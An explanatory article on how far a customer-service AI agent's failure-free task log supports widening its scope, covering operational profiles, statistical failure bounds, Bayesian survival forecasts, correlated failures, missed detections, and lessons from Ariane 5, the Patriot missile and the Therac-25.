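# Extrapolating an AI agent's reliability to conditions its operating history never covered

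## What a reliability record measures

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up or changing data, sending messages or moving money. Its reliability is the probability that it works without failure under stated conditions. A company that runs an agent can log each task, its outcome and the conditions at the time, and this log is the agent's operating history, or record. After some months of good results, the owner often wants to widen the agent's scope (the tasks, permissions and tools it may use), and someone has to decide whether the record justifies doing so.

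Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has completed 3,000 tasks and the log shows no failures. Nearly all the tasks were routine, and six were large refunds. The owner now wants the agent to handle large refunds regularly. The record is a lot of evidence for some purposes, but whether it is enough for this one depends on which tasks the agent completed, how the shop judged them, and how closely the future will resemble the past.

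*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) traces the statistical modelling of software failures to the early 1970s and gives the standard definition of reliability: the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A statement like "this agent is 99.9% reliable" is therefore incomplete without a definition of failure, an amount of use and a description of the conditions.

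The reliability of a program that works on request can be measured over a number of tasks instead of a period of time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. If each task fails with probability Q, independently of the others, then n tasks in a row succeed with probability (1 − Q)ⁿ. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing the next 100 without failure, and about a 37% chance of completing the next 1,000.

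### Tasks, failures and the failure check

A task, which the reliability literature calls a demand, is one complete piece of work that someone gives the agent. It is the unit for counting successes and failures, so assessors need to define its boundaries carefully. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the example of a billing dispute, which may take several exchanges and may end with an answer, a hand-over to a human, a customer who gives up, or a limit on the number of turns. If disputes average five replies each, an assessor who counts replies instead of disputes will record five times as many tasks from the same log, with no more evidence that the agent is reliable.

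Lyu defines a failure as what happens when the user perceives that the software has stopped delivering the expected service, and a fault, or bug, as the cause inside the software. The distinction matters because one fault can cause thousands of failures, or none if no user triggers it. Failures also differ in severity. Zhao's example sets a threshold for serious failures and puts materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the problem is resolved above it. A clumsy sentence falls well below it. If a shop counts all of these together, the total is of little use for decisions about refunds, where the stakes (the size of the loss a failure can cause) are much higher than in an order look-up.

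A record of "3,000 tasks without failure" means that the failure check found no failures in 3,000 tasks. The failure check is the procedure that decides whether an outcome was a failure, and the literature calls it an oracle. It is simple for some systems, such as a nuclear protection system, which should shut the reactor down in every simulated incident. Anyone can see whether it did. A customer-service agent is harder to judge. If the shop learns of wrong refunds only through complaints, it will probably never hear about the ones that were too generous. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which people checking language models' answers overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. An agent can also do something unacceptable before giving the customer a correct final reply, so the check has to cover intermediate actions and side effects.

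### Task classes and the operational profile

A task class is a group of tasks that the assessor treats as alike for counting. The shop's record has five of them:

| Task class | Tasks completed | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Order look-ups | 1,500 | 0.500 |
| Address changes | 720 | 0.240 |
| Small refunds | 540 | 0.180 |
| Cancellations | 234 | 0.078 |
| Large refunds | 6 | 0.002 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1.000 |

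The counts come from a numerical example in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017), an article on what test results can support when the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in testing. The article's main application is nuclear protection systems, and its five classes are identified only by number. The shop and the labels are illustrative.

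The operational profile gives the probability of each task class and operating condition in use. The last column of the table estimates the task-class part for the months the log covers. For an agent, the conditions Zhao lists include the state of the environment, the availability of tools, the agent's permissions and the extent of human intervention. A small refund while the payment system is timing out and a small refund on a quiet day may need separate rows.

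With a profile in hand, the failure probability has a definite meaning: it is the chance that the agent fails on a task drawn at random from that profile. Bishop and Povyakalo write it as a weighted sum:

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Here pᵢ is the share of class i in the operational profile, qᵢ is the probability that the agent fails on a task of that class, and m is the number of classes. Multiplying each class's share by its failure probability and adding the results gives the overall failure probability. The failure probabilities depend mostly on the agent, while the shares depend on the people who use it.

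This is why the same agent can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose the shop's agent never fails on the first four classes but gets one large refund in ten wrong. Large refunds make up 0.002 of the shop's tasks, so the failure probability is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 tasks. If a furniture retailer installs the same agent and a tenth of its tasks are large refunds, its failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100, which is fifty times higher. The first shop would probably have had no warning, because an agent that gets one large refund in ten wrong has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of handling six of them correctly.

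Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show the same effect with measured scores. They tested several models, all since superseded, on two sets of reading questions: BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the assumed mix of the two kinds of question. With nine BoolQ questions to every RACE-H question, the weighted sum gives failure probabilities of about 13% for GPT-4o and 11% for Sonnet 4.5, a difference a user might not notice. With the proportions reversed, GPT-4o fails about 41% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 about 15%.

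Nobody measured those mixes in real use, and the models answered each question in a fresh session, so the figures don't estimate what any actual user experienced. They do show that the profile matters when an agent's performance is uneven. Changing the mix of tasks has little effect on the overall failure probability if the agent is about equally good at everything, but if it is much worse at one class of task, that probability rises with the class's share of the mix. The shop can't tell from its record which kind of agent it has, because six large refunds are too few to show whether the agent is much worse at them.

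Users can differ in their requirements as well as their tasks. One shop may be happy for the agent to pass a difficult case to a human, while another bought the agent to avoid hand-overs and counts each one as a failure. The two shops could have identical logs and correctly report different failure probabilities. Zhao therefore argues that a reliability claim should name the users and their requirements along with the profile.

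The weighted sum also leaves out variation inside each class. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts and saw the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, vary by up to 76 percentage points. That was a small model from 2023, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. Still, the result means that a class's failure probability is an average over the ways customers phrase their requests. Zhao proposes modelling this variation as a second layer, with one distribution for how often a kind of task occurs and another for the forms it takes. The shop could instead split its classes more finely, say by language or by whether the customer attached a document, but it would then have fewer completed tasks in each class to learn from.

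### The profile's origin at Bell Labs

An operational profile is a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used", as John Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) describes it. The concept comes from telephone engineering. In 1973 Musa was managing software at Bell Labs, under pressure to deliver more reliable programs faster and more cheaply, as he recalled in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. Musa's *The Operational Profile* (1996) dates the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto. The three wanted to make testing, and the reliability measurements it produced, as realistic as possible. The idea became a working method in the early 1990s through Musa's conference overview, *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (1992), and then the 1993 journal article, which set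 out a systematic way to determine a profile.

Musa's standard illustration is a call-forwarding service, adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax calls made up 17% of its expected use, so they received 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. Musa found that frequencies of use were usually easier to get than engineers feared. They could often get these from an earlier release or a similar product. Otherwise, the business case for the new product had to contain some estimate of use. Musa also held that a profile with errors was far better than none.

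This seems right for allocating test cases, since running a few too many fax tests does little harm. Misjudging how often a task occurs matters more in decisions about rare and expensive tasks. If large refunds turn out to be 2% of the shop's tasks instead of 0.2%, the failure probability in the illustration above rises tenfold.

Musa's engineers had to estimate the operational profile before release. The owner of a running agent can read the past profile from the log but still has to forecast the future one. Lyu notes that software does not wear out as hardware does, but its reliability can fall when the way people use it changes abruptly. Widening an agent's scope is a deliberate change of this kind.

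### Finding faults and estimating reliability

A long list of successful tasks is not always evidence about failure probability. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) separated two functions of system testing. One is to find the inputs on which the software fails, so that programmers can correct the underlying faults. The other is to establish whether the software works well enough to pass to the next stage. For this second function, they had testers choose cases in proportion to the operational profile.

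Zhao applies the distinction to language models, using the names debug testing and acceptance testing, and compares them to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, while an examiner follows a set route meant to resemble ordinary driving. The number of mistakes a learner makes in an hour of practising the hardest manoeuvre would be a poor guide to how often they will make mistakes on the way to work.

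The two kinds of testing can give very different results because users trigger some faults far more often than others. Zhao cites as evidence a 1984 study by Edward Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix many bugs over several months and barely reduce the number of failures its users experience.

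Public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are mostly closer to debug testing. Benchmark designers tend to choose difficult tasks that expose weaknesses, without any particular user's profile in mind. So if an agent fails 40 of 200 refund cases that testers designed to trip it up, that doesn't show it will fail on a fifth of the shop's real refunds. Nor would a perfect benchmark score show that the agent's failure probability in the shop is low. Testers can correct for a deliberately skewed choice of cases by reweighting the results, if they know how they chose the cases and the cases cover all the tasks in question.

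An operating history is close to an acceptance test designed by the customers. They brought tasks in their natural proportions, in their own words and on their bad days, so the shop's 3,000 successes are evidence about the agent's failure probability in a way that 3,000 hand-picked test cases would not be. That evidence applies to the customers' usage profile. Even for that profile, determining how low a failure probability the record supports requires confidence bounds, because an agent with no failures so far can still have a failure probability above zero.

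When tasks arrive in their natural proportions, the record also contains very few from the rare classes. Customers asked for a large refund six times in 3,000 tasks, and at that rate the shop would need another 47,000 tasks to see 94 more. The shop could estimate how often the agent fails on large refunds much more quickly by giving the agent a few hundred realistic requests for them in a test environment. It would still have to work out separately how often large refunds will come up once the agent's scope is wider.

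## Calculating what the record supports if nothing changes

If the shop keeps the same agent, tools and mix of requests, it can use the record of 3,000 tasks without a failure to calculate an upper bound on the agent's failure probability and to forecast how long the clean run will last. Both calculations depend on assumptions about the tasks and the log that may not hold in customer service.

### The bound from a record with no failures

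The bound follows from the chance of n successes in a row, (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the agent's failure probability. If q were 0.01, the shop's 3,000 successes would be a freak event, with less than one chance in a trillion. If q were 0.0001, they would be unsurprising, with a chance of 74%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value in between at which a clean record would have had just a 5% chance:

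(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = −2.996. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

For the shop this is 3/3,000, or 0.001. The record supports the claim that the agent fails on no more than about one task in 1,000, provided the tasks keep coming in the same proportions. The approximation is poor for very short records, so the exact equation is better for the six large refunds alone. It gives a bound of 0.39, which means those six successes are compatible with an agent that gets more than a third of large refunds wrong.

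The 95% means that an agent with a failure probability above 0.001 would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this record. It is not the probability that this agent's failure probability is 0.001 or lower, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before seeing the record.

Supporting the same bound with higher confidence takes more tasks. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the equation gives a bound of about 4.6/n, which is 0.0015 for the shop. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example, in which 4,602 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 0.001 at 99% confidence. The example assumes that the failure check is perfect and that the test cases follow the operational profile.

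The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s shows how much a factor of ten can matter. The software that shuts the reactor down originally had to have a failure probability no worse than 0.0001. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so they reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 0.001 would be enough. Extensive tests on representative demands later supported the weaker figure at high confidence. By the formula above, supporting the original figure at 99% confidence would have required about 46,000 failure-free demands.

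### When the record contains failures

If the log showed one failure in 3,000 tasks, the bound would be the value of q at which a record with at most one failure had a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 4.74/n, and the same reasoning for two failures gives about 6.30/n. The shop's bound would rise from 0.001 to 0.0016 after one failure and 0.0021 after two. To get back to 0.001, the shop would need a record of about 4,740 tasks with one failure, or 6,300 with two.

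Fixing the cause of a failure does not justify dropping only that failure from the count. In the nuclear industry, engineers who find a failure in a protection system usually fix the system and restart the test with a new sequence of demands, because the repaired software is no longer the software they were testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

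### Forecasting the next tasks

The owner may care more about the chance of getting through the next few months without a failure than about the failure probability per task. If that probability were exactly 0.001, the agent would have a 5% chance of completing another 3,000 tasks without a failure. But 0.001 is near the high end of the values consistent with the record, and the true value is probably lower. A forecast should average over all the possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the record better.

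This requires a prior, meaning a distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities before any data come in. The simplest is uniform, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes, each value q gets a weight of (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that it would have produced them. A general formula in Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, then gives the chance of m more successes as a ratio of two integrals over q from 0 to 1:

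∫(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dq ÷ ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m = n, this is almost exactly one half, so an agent with a clean record has roughly even odds of completing as many tasks again without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same rule for continuously running software, using hours instead of tasks.

| Further tasks | Chance of no failure, uniform prior | Chance of no failure if q is exactly 1/3,002 |
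|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 12,000 | 20% | 2% |

The last column uses a common shortcut, which treats the average failure probability as the true value. With a uniform prior, that average is 1/3,002 after 3,000 successes. Strigini and Wright proved that the shortcut never overstates the chance of survival, and the table shows that it can understate it badly over long periods. This happens because an agent of uncertain quality might be extremely good, and extremely good agents account for most of the long clean runs. For example, a system with a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing every time has an average failure probability of 0.01, yet it has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A system known to fail once in 10,000 demands has only a 90% chance of surviving 1,000, even though its average failure probability is a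 hundred times lower.

The average is still the right figure for predicting how many failures will occur. The expected number of failures in m tasks is m times the average, however uncertain the assessor is, so the shop should expect about one failure in its next 3,000 tasks. An owner who can absorb an occasional wrong refund can budget for that number. If a single failure would be a disaster, the 50% chance of at least one is more relevant.

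These forecasts depend on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, puts more weight on failure probabilities close to 0 and 1, which raises the chance of running as long again without a failure from 50% to 71%. An assessor who can't justify a complete prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few prior beliefs and gives the worst conclusion compatible with them and the data. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives these worst-case forecasts for records with and without failures.

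### Very low failure probabilities

Halving the bound requires twice as many tasks without a failure. To support a failure probability of at most one in a million, the shop would need 3 million tasks without a failure, which would take 250 years at 1,000 tasks a month.

Aviation engineers ran into this problem long ago. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the even-odds rule, an observer with no prior beliefs would have to watch 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of seeing another 10⁹ hours without failure. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers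 Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

The best-known figure of this kind concerns driverless cars. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. This is the 3/n rule again, with miles in place of tasks. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The underlying study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving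 alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Simulation can shorten the wait when tests run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for their target, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives an input once a month would need 16 days. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own paper two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the failure check are trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed limit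 on what testing can show, although others often attribute a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can practically collect.

### Related tasks

All the calculations so far assume that task outcomes are independent. Suppose a courier loses a van-load of parcels and 200 customers ask the shop's agent the same question on the same afternoon. The agent will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so those 200 tasks provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would. Failures can also cluster because a first failure corrupts the software's internal state, or because conditions get steadily harder.

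Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, measured the effect with a model that adds one quantity, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals q, outcomes are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. An agent that fails on one task in 1,000 then has a 74% chance of producing the shop's clean record, compared with 5% if its failures are independent. The upper bound rises to about 0.01, the same bound the shop would get from 300 independent tasks. If λ is 1, every outcome repeats the first, so a system with a failure probability just above 0.0001 has almost a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

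The shop can't estimate λ from its log, because a record without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. It has to judge λ from how the tasks arose. One cautious approach is to count each group of closely related tasks, such as the 200 questions about lost parcels, as a single task.

Even a slight suspicion that outcomes are clustered can undermine a long clean record. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes are positively related and wants to know whether the failure probability is below 0.0001. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that it is rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run makes an unreliable system with independent failures implausible, but a run of any length is consistent with an unreliable system whose tests were all easy or whose failures went undetected.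 A good system that fails very occasionally becomes a less plausible explanation as the run grows, because it should have failed by now.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't mean the shop should worry more with every success. In a follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that confidence levels off instead of collapsing if the assessor has grounds to believe the software may contain no faults. They consider fault-free software plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for autonomous vehicles, which rely on imperfect machine learning. An agent built on a language model is more like the vehicles. They also found that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a record with none, since isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

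### Logs that do not separate kinds of failure

Many logs record that a task failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a cautious analysis sometimes can't make up for the missing detail. Their example is a monitor in an autonomous vehicle that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Before seeing any data, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's failure probability is no higher than about 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a somewhat looser bound.

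While the monitor has no failures, the level of detail in the log makes no difference. Suppose it then fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times more than an assessor who knows only that there was a failure would calculate. The 10¹³ figure assumes a stated minimum rate for each kind of failure. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no number of further successes is enough.

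The less detailed log leads to the more optimistic answer because it gives only a total count of failures, not which kinds of mistake the monitor made. A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so seeing that mistake even once would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of failures that the log allows and use the lowest confidence that results.

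The shop will never handle 10¹¹ tasks, and these figures depend on the very strict target. The same problem could still arise on a smaller scale if a log entry marked "failed" could mean either a needless hand-over or a refund to a stranger. Recording the kind of failure when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it later.

### Failures that the check missed

Salako and Muhammad assume that every entry in the log is correct. A shop that relies on complaints can't assume this. Suppose its failure check catches a fraction s of failures, at random. Recorded failures then occur with probability sq per task, and a clean log puts a bound on sq instead of q:

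q ≈ 3/(sn)

The shop's bound doubles to 0.002 if the check catches half of all failures, and rises to 0.01 if it catches one in ten. The check catches almost no over-generous refunds (s is close to zero), so a clean log of any length supports almost no bound on how often they happen.

Where staff or software do the checking, the shop can estimate s by planting outcomes it knows are wrong and measuring the share the check catches. It can also have careful auditors re-examine a random sample of tasks. If they re-examine 300 and find no failures, the sample supports a bound of 3/300, or 0.01, however poor the everyday check is. The audit would have to cover all 3,000 tasks to restore the original bound of 0.001.

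Human supervision can hide failures too. If staff correct a refund before it goes out and the log shows only the final amount, the agent's mistake counts as a success. The record then reflects the combined work of the agent and the staff, so it could make the agent look much safer than it would be with less supervision.

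## Listing what will differ in the new conditions

The shop's bound of one failure in 1,000 tasks applies while the agent, its tools, its customers and its supervisors stay as they were. Regularly handling large refunds will change at least one of these, and probably several. Someone has to list what will differ before anyone can recalculate the bound.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use "context" for both the system and the conditions it operates in, so a software update and a move to a new city both count as changes of context. They object to the common practice of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it. Full reuse can make an assessor overconfident, and discarding the record wastes evidence that cost a lot to collect. Many changes affect only part of a record, so comparing the old and new contexts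 item by item often lets an assessor keep the rest. A higher refund limit, for instance, has little bearing on the record of the shop's 1,500 order look-ups.

| Item | What to look up in the log | What to calculate if it will differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Number of tasks in each class | Failure probability with each class reweighted by its new share |
| Range of inputs | Smallest and largest amounts, longest messages, languages, file types | Risk from situations the record does not contain |
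| Length of operation | Steps per task, longest session, time since the last restart | Chance of success on longer tasks |
| Stakes | Largest loss that one failure could have caused | A stricter target for the failure probability |
| Tools and permissions | Tools available, and how often the agent used each | A separate count for tasks that use the new tool |
| Version of the agent | Model, instructions and settings for each task | How much of the older record to carry over |
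| Safeguards and people | Approvals, corrections, blocked actions, hand-overs | Failure probability with corrected mistakes counted as failures |

For each item, the assessor writes the value from the log beside the value expected under the proposal. If the log has no value, it is safer to treat the item as different, because nobody can show that it matches. One proposal usually changes several items. Regular large refunds would alter the shop's mix of tasks and raise the stakes, and the agent may need permission to pay out larger sums. The refunds might also attract different customers, since a shop that automatically refunds large sums is a better target for fraud.

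A list of differences can miss dependencies that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A team could try something similar in a test environment by disconnecting one tool or data source at a time and seeing which tasks fail.

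### Inputs outside the recorded range

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement, was nearly the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software. The official Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a single conversion of a number from one format to another.

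The number was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the software converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit's computer shut down. A backup unit with identical software had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

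On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number could not reach the limit during the 40 seconds that mattered. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have improved the statistical bound for Ariane 4 but given no evidence about this fault.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error of this kind, but they protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left out the other three because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The part of the software that failed served no purpose after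 lift-off. The Board presumed that the team had kept it because it seemed unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The Board's recommendations included making all restrictions on the use of equipment explicit and checking the software's unstated assumptions about input values against them. For an agent, this means finding the smallest and largest recorded value of each quantity that could matter, such as the refund amount, the number of items in an order or the length of the customer's message. If the new refund limit is five times the largest refund in the log, refunds near that limit are outside the recorded range, however many small ones the agent has handled. Using a second copy of the same agent as a check is risky because both copies may fail on the same input, as Ariane's primary and backup systems did.

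An input can fall within the range of earlier inputs and still be unfamiliar. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In that mode, it routinely fails at its normal job. The operating history that a supplier gives a customer would usually leave out maintenance sessions, so the customer would see no such failures. If the combination then turns up occasionally in the customer's own use, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

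### Longer operation

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. According to the US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery failed to track the missile because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran.

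The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the army generally kept batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for use in its calculations, and this error grew with the count. The area where the radar looked for a Scud was off by 7 metres after one hour, 55 metres after 8 hours, and 137 metres after about 20 hours, which was enough to miss the target. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and at 100 hours the error was 687 metres.

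For a fault like this, the longest continuous run matters more than the total hours of service. If every crew had restarted its battery after a few hours, the army could have accumulated thousands of hours of good service without ever running a battery long enough to expose the fault.

The army had a warning two weeks before the attack, when Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50%, the point at which tracking failed, after about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed other crews were not running their batteries for 8 hours or more. They told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after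 the attack. US commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them, fearing the recorders might shut the system down.

An agent can accumulate errors too, if it keeps notes between tasks or carries a long conversation forward. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for using an operating history include that each run starts from a known state, with nothing left over from the one before. The shop should therefore record how long the agent had been running when each task began, and compare early tasks with late ones. If the log has no sessions longer than a day, the shop can restart the agent daily to stay within its record, but this won't work for a single task that takes longer than any in the log.

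### Safeguards and the people around the agent

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Its manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe treatment, but AECL relied more on software for the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of these hardware safeguards (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

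The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident with the machine. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the patient needed electron treatment, and quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made during that time. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, a second patient received an overdose in the same way and also died.

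The hospital's physicist found that the overdose depended on how fast the operator edited the prescription, and this operator had become faster with experience. A failure could therefore become more likely as an operator got used to the keyboard, even if the machine and the treatments stayed the same.

The Therac-20 contained the same fault as the machine at Tyler. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students began using it, and then not again for months. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, found that unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the fault. Protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was at risk. Anyone who looked only at injuries would have thought the software was sound, because the evidence of the fault was in the history of blown fuses.

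AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing, including in the field, had reduced them. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe in a new system because it was heavily used in an old one. They see safety as a quality of the whole system, not of the software alone. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware backups and interlocks in safety-critical systems.

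The same reasoning applies to an agent whose actions a person approves. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action with probability q and the reviewer catches and corrects a fraction r of these mistakes. Failures then reach customers with probability

(1 − r)q

A clean record of 3,000 approved tasks supports an upper bound of 0.001 on the product of the agent's failure probability and the reviewer's probability of missing a failure. If the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, the agent's own failure probability could be as high as 0.01. Removing the reviewer could then increase the number of failures tenfold, even if the agent and its tasks stayed the same. A record earned under human approval therefore supports continuing to use the agent with the reviewer.

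The shop can separate the two if it logs both the action the agent proposed and the action that went ahead. If staff corrected 30 of 3,000 proposals, the agent working alone would have failed on at least 1% of them. The log should also record every time an automatic safeguard, such as a refund limit in the payment system, blocked an action, because these blocks are failures that the safeguard prevented.

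Reviewers can change too. The Tyler operator was used to frequent harmless stops, so when the machine paused with an unexplained error message, she pressed the key to proceed and it fired again. Someone who has approved thousands of correct refunds may also become less careful, particularly if requests increase and staffing does not. The time spent on each approval is therefore worth recording. If it is likely to fall, the old value of r may be too high even though a human still approves every refund.

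### How regulators test relevance

Safety engineers call a component "proven in use" when its operating history is good enough to support reusing it. The term appears in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) international standard for electronic safety systems. The IEC's specification for reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows the claim only for the lower two of the standard's four safety levels and requires a description of the software that covers its previous use. It also warns that hidden internal states can affect how software behaves, even when the recorded conditions recur exactly.

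Guidance on the standard covers much of the information in the checklist. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) lists evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", recorded hours of use, records of software revisions, and proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the reliability data. A summary by Omron, a maker of automation equipment, adds that assessors should consider the consequences of failure and the novelty of the design, and should restrict the component to the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements. Under that restriction, an agent's good record with small refunds would not automatically extend to large ones.

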